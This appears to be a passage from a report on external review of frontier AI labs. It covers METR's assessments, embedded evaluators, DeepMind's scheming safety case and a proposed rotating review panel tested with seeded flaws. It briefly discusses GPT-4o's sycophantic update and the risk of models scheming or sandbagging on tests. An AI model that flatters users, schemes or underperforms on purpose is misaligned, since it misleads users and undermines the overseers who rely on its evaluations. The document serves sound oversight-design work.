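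Two reviews that agree are stronger evidence if the reviewers worked separately. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for METR's 2025 review. In March 2026, for the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it also shared a draft of its internal review. This saved METR time and showed it where Anthropic's staff already had doubts. But an outsider who starts from the insiders' list of weaknesses may focus on those same weaknesses. Anthropic also had an internal review of the February report, which it passed to METR in March. The miscounted answer was still in the report at the end of April.

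On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, even though some of its own expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The update flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its automated tests had gone well and that people who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had no number to weigh against these good results. It later admitted that launching the update was "the wrong call".

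The testers lost the argument because they had only an impression to set against the other side's measurements. They were employees, so nobody could have dismissed them as newcomers who didn't understand the company. An external assessor with a vague worry would presumably do worse. Flattery isn't one of the catastrophic risks that labs write risk reports about, but some of those risks are just as hard to measure. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let impressions like the testers' block a launch.

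Outsiders have also changed a lab's methods before a release. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, a model whose weights anyone could download and retrain, OpenAI retrained it to be dangerous to estimate the worst a criminal could do with it. Few organisations could have repeated such an expensive experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors, including METR, to criticise its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the retraining in response, and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected others. This published response is the nearest thing in AI to INPO's rule that a plant must respond to every finding, although OpenAI decided for itself whether its response was good enough, a judgement that INPO makes for plants.

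In 2025 two rival labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their own safety tests on each other's models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's reasoning that there are too many possible tests for one team to think of them all. This exchange was much smaller than the one between Los Alamos and Livermore, because testing a rival's model does not require reading its risk assessment.

All these cases come from companies that volunteered for scrutiny and could choose what was reviewed. Nobody has a list of the reviews that labs declined or the errors that reviewers missed, so we can't estimate from the handful of published findings how often an outsider catches a mistake.

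### How independent are the assessors?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors in OpenAI's pilot have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the four can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

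OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the company was opening up the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. But Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but insists that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since Goodfire's main readers will be the people it is assessing.

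The advantage of narrow access is that an assessor with a precise question can finish in six weeks. Transluce may well learn how good OpenAI's tests for deception are. It is much less likely to find a danger that OpenAI has never thought to test for, and most shared blind spots are of that kind.

Employees also have to be willing to talk to assessors. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings show the danger of letting AI companies supervise themselves. He helps whistleblowers in the industry, so he is not neutral, but staff who fear for their jobs will tell an assessor less, whatever the agreement allows.

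Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticises the arrangement at Anthropic on different grounds. He thinks METR is too close to the company socially, has too few staff, and has no power that Anthropic couldn't take away. He supports the first point by citing METR's disclosures that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from the labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these to a company might not be allowed to audit it.

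METR's main defence against capture is that it accepts no payment for its assessments, though labs do give it free access to their models. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, which should also help with the shortage of staff. This makes it less dependent than the factory auditors whose reports were milder when the factory paid. Bias from friendship or a shared outlook is harder to rule out. At the NIH, the reviewers who knew a field best were also the ones who favoured it. METR did publicly call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But it has agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on automated research both times, and nobody can yet tell whether that is because the risk was low or because the two groups see AI in the same way.

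Using a different assessor would help to separate these explanations. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture's consultants are unlikely to share METR's friends or assumptions, though they may know less about how a safety test can mislead. Anthropic gives these other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish than it gives METR, so if one of them disagreed with METR, the reason might only be that they had seen different things.

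Gyges is right that METR's access depends on Anthropic's goodwill, and every other assessor described here depended on a lab's goodwill too. But the terms have become looser. Under OpenAI's 2025 contracts, assessors needed approval to publish. METR disclosed in its May 2026 review that Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it did neither. By October Anthropic had given up the veto and kept only the right to redact. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI still wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This is standard practice for security flaws, but it gives the company some control over when bad news comes out.

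The public can hold a company to such terms only if it knows them. Apollo Research and Transluce have both secured the right to explain how restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that this is enough. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI might escape human control, and labs don't make standardised claims that anyone could verify. Until they do, she argues, it is premature to talk of "auditing", and people need to see the evidence and argue about it openly.

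Some of the evidence will probably stay secret, so it matters who else can read it. Transluce's complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to that committee. Unlike the assessors, the committee can delay a release.

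## How could a lab build rotation into its capability and deployment reviews?

METR and the other external assessors see only what a lab agrees to show them for each assessment. A lab that wanted outside judgment in all its decisions would need standing rules on who reviews, what they read and who must respond to them. Researchers have published several designs for such rules, most of them since late 2025.

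### Auditors, embedded assessors and safety-case reviewers

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) wants labs to adopt a standard practice of listed companies, an internal audit team that works for the company but reports to its board of directors instead of its executives. Internal audit is part of a division of labour that companies call the three lines, which Schuett also applied to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). At a lab, the people who build and release models would be responsible for the risks, risk specialists would help and challenge them, and internal audit would tell the board how far to trust what both groups report.

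Schuett's auditors would question how the lab chooses its tests, sit in when the team discusses the results, and challenge interpretations that suit the company. They would also listen to whistleblowers and check whether the lab follows its own safety framework. Schuett concedes that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors, that few people know both auditing and AI, and that an auditor who finds a flawed method could delay a release by weeks or months.

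In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe three areas an internal audit team could examine. It could check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do; whether the systems around the model, such as filters, logs and access controls, work; or whether the company's governance puts decisions in the hands of the right people with the right information. The disabled filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms were a systems failure, so an auditor who checked only the capability tests would have missed them. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. They favor an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists, because the most sensitive material can then stay with employees.

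Other proposals rely on external assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties verify a company's safety and security claims using non-public information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessors would get the same access as employees who do similar work. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, asks each lab to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with one another and with the lab's staff.

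Outsiders can also review a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), engineers in older safety-critical industries maintain the safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

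DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and concluded that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers, some of whom came from safety engineering, pointed to two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of mistaken orders. In both cases one change got past ordinary controls. Most AI researchers have probably heard of the CrowdStrike crash, but someone writing about scheming could easily overlook it.

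The reviewers also judged the value of their own review, and they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make any decisions. Their paper therefore supports the claim that outsiders can find gaps in a safety case more strongly than the claim that finding them changes decisions.

### A procedure in nine steps

A lab could combine the ideas in the table with rotation. "Evidence" means that an experiment or a large set of records measured the effect of something similar, though never in an AI lab. "Analogy" means that another organisation or review team did it with apparent success, or suffered from not doing it. "Judgment" means that the idea rests on reasoning alone.

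| Step | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a varied pool | Analogy | NASA's engineering centre and INPO mix their own staff with people from elsewhere |
| 2. Exclude people with a stake | Evidence | Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid them |
| 3. Brief the newcomers | Analogy | Barrett and colleagues trained reviewers who were new to safety cases |
| 4. Show them the raw results | Analogy | Auditors at Davis-Besse praised a cleaning they had seen only on paper |
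| 5. Collect written verdicts before any discussion | Evidence, but indirect | Individuals with all the facts did better than teams in which only one member had them |
| 6. Let people with unshared facts speak first | Judgment | Groups overlook such facts, but a different speaking order may not fix that |
| 7. Answer every objection in writing | Analogy | INPO makes nuclear plants do this |
| 8. Take dissent to the person who decides | Analogy | NASA's centre could take a disagreement to the head of the agency |
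| 9. Protect reviewers from reprisals | Judgment | People who fear for their jobs will probably say less |

### Choosing and briefing the outsiders

The head of internal audit, or someone else outside the team under review, should draw the names for each review. If a panel has two seats for outsiders, one could go to a specialist in the model's main risk and the other to someone from another discipline who is good at testing arguments. The pool should include people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, so that the lab doesn't end up with another Team B.

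The lab should exclude anyone whose bonus, promotion or research depends on the model. It should also exclude people who recently built the tests or safeguards under review, for whom Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period. Employees who own shares in the company have a stake in every release, which a cooling-off period would not remove. At least one of the two seats should therefore go to someone who neither works for the lab nor owns shares in it.

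Newcomers need to learn how a review works without simply adopting the team's assumptions. Barrett and colleagues recommend that new reviewers read the background material separately, then attend a workshop with an expert from outside the review team. There they would practise on a small safety case that another group had already reviewed, and compare their results with that group's. This suits rotation because the lab can reuse the exercise for each newcomer and see what each tends to miss.

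The briefing should also include the original danger threshold, every later change to it, and the objections still open from the last review. The new engineers at Davis-Besse lacked this kind of history. An outgoing reviewer can pass it on more neutrally than the team can.

### Raw results, secrets and dangerous biology

Outsiders need the transcripts, the failed runs and the individual survey answers to spot errors like Anthropic's miscounted reply. According to Gomez and colleagues, an auditor can judge from policies and procedures whether a safeguard is well designed, but needs interviews, incident records and logs to find out whether it works. If the lab withholds these, the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects the conclusions.

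Each reviewer rotated in is another person who might leak something. For most material, a dozen more people add little risk, since thousands at the company already have access. But for the most hazardous biology, the lab may allow only a dozen people to read the transcripts, and a dozen more would double the number.

Labs can reduce the risk without refusing access. They can have reviewers work in a clean room, a secure workspace that reviewers can't take files out of. They can also limit how much material each reviewer can open and for how long. OpenAI set similar limits when it gave Apollo Research temporary, rate-limited access to the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. Only a biologist with clearance needs to read the dangerous transcripts. The other outsider can work from the scores, the grading rules and the biologist's written answer on each factual claim. The lab might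 rotate these biologists more slowly than other reviewers, because few people are qualified and each new one adds to the risk.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that assessors may also need to hide their test questions from the lab, because a test loses its value once developers can prepare a model for it. The confidentiality rules should therefore bind both sides.

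### Writing before talking

Everyone on the panel, including the insiders, should read the material alone and write down a verdict, the probability that it is wrong, the weakest claim in the report, and any relevant facts the others may not know. The outsiders should do this before they see the lab's own internal review. Barrett and colleagues likewise advise reviewers to decide which parts of a safety case are weakest before they read the developer's opinion.

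In their own review, each of the six reviewers first read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down their doubts. Together, these lists contained many of the problems that the group later developed in detail. When the reviewers went back to the lists at the end, they also found several significant points that nobody had followed up, including that DeepMind had examined whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. Without such lists, a panel could lose these points for good.

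The same exercise supports the common objection that outsiders' criticism will be shallow. Reviewers with more experience of AI, model testing and safety engineering spotted more problems on first reading. Someone with five days to spare may mostly raise points the team settled months ago. The lab can limit the wasted time by asking each outsider for their five most important objections, along with the claim each one concerns and the evidence that would settle it.

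But a careful reader can ask useful basic questions without understanding language models. DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to invent a definition, which included losses of more than $1 billion. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or use by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

Before the meeting, a chair from outside the team can read the written notes and mark every fact that only one person mentioned. Those people then speak first. This might protect an outsider from what happened to the newcomers in Phlegar and colleagues' experiment, but it might also make the outsider an easy target. Even then, the fact would already be in writing, and the chair could bring the discussion back to it.

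### Answers, dissent and reprisals

After the meeting, the team should answer each objection in writing. It can accept the objection and change the report, reject it with a reason, or say what further test would settle it and by when. OpenAI did part of this when it published its responses to recommendations about gpt-oss. The chair, not the team, should decide whether an answer is good enough. Nobody should drop an objection merely because the release date has arrived.

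The executive who decides should receive the outsiders' original, unedited verdicts, along with the team's conclusion and any unresolved objections. A committee of the board should receive the same papers, because the executive may also want to release the model.

Even so, reviewers may be reluctant to block a launch. An internal outsider may have friends on the product team who have worked on the model for a year, and an external assessor may want the lab to invite them back. A formal veto might make them more reluctant, because people hesitate to use a power with such large consequences. The lab could instead let any one outsider trigger a pause of five working days, during which the executive has to answer the objection in writing. If outsiders did this in three of 12 reviews a year, the pauses would total 15 working days. Reviewers seem likely to use this smaller power more readily than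 a veto, though nobody has tested this.

A recent dispute at OpenAI shows why a lab should write its rules against reprisals in advance. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company fired three safety staff that autumn. Two had worked on its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. One of these, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, and he said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. The company said all three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and it did not link the firings to METR. The public can't tell which account is right, but the firings could frighten staff either way, and the three wrote that staff were now "afraid to speak".

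A lab could avoid some of this uncertainty by listing what panel members may discuss and with whom. It could bar managers from considering a panel member's review work when they set pay or promotions, and require the board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who has served on a panel in the past year. An external assessor could get similar protection from a contract that forbids the lab from ending it early because it dislikes a verdict.

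A lab could follow every step and still use the panel mainly for show. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight. The risk is greater with a rotating panel, because a company could fill it with its own employees and then claim it no longer needs METR. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. Likewise, a panel appointed by the lab can't replace an assessor that chooses its own questions and publishes its own conclusions.

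After each review, the lab could publish how many of the outsiders were its own employees, how many objections the outsiders raised, and how many of those the team accepted, rejected or left unresolved. These numbers would let the public judge the panel better, and the lab could release them even when the objections themselves have to stay secret.

### How the two reviews differ

A capability review depends heavily on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model with better prompts, tools, extra training or more attempts. Suppose a model completes a step in making a weapon on 10 percent of attempts. A single attempt will probably fail, but ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success (one minus 0.9 to the tenth power). A report based on one attempt per task could therefore miss an ability that a patient attacker would discover.

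Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The panel should ask what score would have crossed the threshold and whether the team chose that score before seeing the results. It should also ask whether the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

The panel then has to compare what the tests measured with what the report claims. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked expert-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks. The tests only weakly supported the claim the safety case depended on, that the model would lack such stealth in real use.

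The best time to involve outsiders in a capability review is before testing begins. They can then object to the test plan while it is still easy to change, and the team can't later accuse them of changing the standards partway through. This also reduces delay, the main drawback Schuett expects, because the team is less likely to need to repeat the work.

A deployment review covers the model together with its safeguards, its users and the company's ability to respond when something goes wrong. OpenAI has let outside testers in biology and cybersecurity try versions of a model with and without safeguards. The version without safeguards suits a capability review because it shows what the model can do, while the version with them suits a deployment review because it shows what an ordinary user could get out of it.

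The most useful outsider here may be a security engineer or somebody who has run a large online service. They should ask for a list of every way anyone can reach the model, including staff, contractors and business customers, then check which safeguards run on each. They should also ask who reads the alerts at night and how quickly the company could withdraw the model. The lab should hold this review before its own employees start using the model widely, rather than shortly before a public release.

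Pressure to ship is strongest at the deployment review. The capability review may have finished weeks earlier, and the marketing department may already have a release date. The outsiders should give their verdict before the lab announces a date. They should judge only whether the safeguards are adequate and leave the executive to weigh the remaining risk against the benefits. Otherwise, an outsider who thinks the safeguards are weak may talk themselves into approving the release because the product looks valuable, and nobody reading the verdict could tell that this had happened.

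### Staffing twelve reviews a year

Suppose a lab releases six models a year and holds a capability review and a deployment review for each. Every panel has four insiders and two outsiders. Each outsider serves on two consecutive reviews, and one new outsider joins each time:

| Review | New outsider | Returning outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, capability | B | A |
| Model 1, deployment | C | B |
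| Model 2, capability | D | C |
| Model 2, deployment | E | D |

The 12 reviews have 24 outside seats, and each person fills two, so the lab needs 12 people a year. At five days per review, together they work 120 days, a little over half of one employee's working year.

The staggered starts also help because, when the panel reviews the deployment of Model 1, B remembers what the tests found and where they were weak, while C has no earlier verdict to defend. Knowing that C will read B's notes may also encourage B to be thorough, much as Chinese audit partners seem to work harder just before a successor takes over.

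Rotation would take more than 120 days of work. Two days of briefing for each newcomer would add 24 days. If the outsiders raise ten objections per review and each takes half a day to answer, insiders will spend another 60 days a year responding. Two people also can't cover biology, hacking and security, so the lab would have to pay other specialists to check particular claims.

Five days doesn't allow much depth, either. Barrett and colleagues each worked about one day a week for three months, so their review of a single safety case took nearly 80 working days. The two outsiders on this panel would have ten days between them. They could test a few important claims but couldn't produce their own risk analysis. Doing all 12 reviews at the greater length would take more than 900 working days a year, and a three-month review might finish after the next model was ready. A lab could instead choose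 one or two reviews a year for a full study, preferably without telling the team in advance which ones.

### How long should each outsider serve?

Ball and colleagues' FDA data favor a single visit, while the research on familiarity favors longer terms. The choice has surprisingly little effect on the total cost:

| Reviews per outsider | Outsiders needed each year | Days of reviewing | Days of briefing | Total days |
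|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 120 | 48 | 168 |
| 2 | 12 | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| 4 | 6 | 120 | 12 | 132 |

Having each outsider serve for one review instead of four adds only 36 days a year, but the lab must find four times as many qualified people and trust them all with its secrets. For most labs, recruitment and secrecy will limit rotation more than money will.

Limiting each outsider to two reviews is a compromise based more on judgment than evidence. It is easier to defend if different teams write the capability and deployment assessments, because the outsider's second review is then their first of that team. If one small group writes both, the FDA data give some reason to limit each outsider to one review. Either way, outsiders could return after a break. With a pool of 36 people, each would serve once every three years, and many others would have reviewed the team in between.

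### Planting errors to see who finds them

A lab that adopts this procedure should test whether it works. It could use seeded flaws, which are errors put into a document on purpose, and check whether the panel finds them. Airport security does something similar, with software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags to check whether screeners notice. Counting objections isn't enough, since a new panel might raise more of them without finding more real errors.

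One trusted person would keep the list of flaws. Everyone on the panel would know that the draft contained flaws, but not how many or where. The person with the list would reveal them after collecting the written verdicts and before the discussion, so that no false statement could reach the executive. The lab would also count mistaken objections, because a panel that objected to every sentence would catch every flaw.

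Suppose panels of six insiders catch 50 percent of seeded flaws, and the lab wants to know whether panels with two outsiders catch 65 percent. Both have six members, so the comparison doesn't confuse the effect of outsiders with the effect of having more people. The number of flaws needed for each type of panel is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference when none exists to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. With catch rates of 0.5 and 0.65, this comes to 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 167 flaws for each type of panel.

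If the lab puts five flaws into each of 12 reviews and alternates between the two types of panel, it collects 60 results a year. Collecting the 334 it needs would take more than five and a half years, and by then its models, tests and staff would all have changed.

Even that estimate is optimistic, because the formula treats every flaw as an independent trial. In practice, a panel will tend to catch or miss most of the five flaws in a report together, depending on how alert it is. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between flaws in the same report, the lab would need 40 percent more flaws and nearly eight years. Without that correlation, the lab could detect a much larger improvement, from 50 to 80 percent, with 72 flaws in a little over a year.

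Labs could speed this up by pooling their results. Four labs with 12 reviews each would collect 334 results in about 17 months. They would only have to share how many flaws each panel caught, which reveals little about their models.

A single lab could have two panels read every seeded report, one with outsiders and one without. Because both panels would be tested on the same flaws, differences in difficulty between reports wouldn't skew the comparison. If the panels agreed on 70 percent of the flaws, either both catching or both missing each one, about 103 flaws would be enough, which would take less than two years. But the 12 extra panels a year, with six people working five days each, would take 360 working days.

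Rerunning past reviews whose errors the lab now knows would be easier, with shorter sessions and no release waiting on the result. Each panel would receive only the information available at the time of the original review. Unpublished reports with errors that the lab found later would make better tests than the February report that overlooked Anthropic's contractor platforms, because that error is now public. Nobody on either panel should have heard about the errors in the reports used.

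The choice of flaws matters as much as their number, because insiders can only plant errors they can imagine. People outside the lab should therefore write at least some of the flaws, modelled on problems outsiders have found in real reports. They could leave out a platform, describe a follow-up that checked only the alarming answers, or draw a conclusion broader than the test supports. Even then, a high catch rate would show only that the panel can find known kinds of error.

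The staggered schedule also lets a lab test rotation without paying for extra panels. Every review has one new and one returning outsider, who write their verdicts on the same report independently, so the lab can compare how many seeded flaws each caught. Since almost everyone starts as the newcomer and returns for the next review, differences in individual skill would largely cancel out over time. The lab could try a longer term if the returning outsiders caught more flaws, and would have a reason to limit each outsider to one review if they caught fewer.
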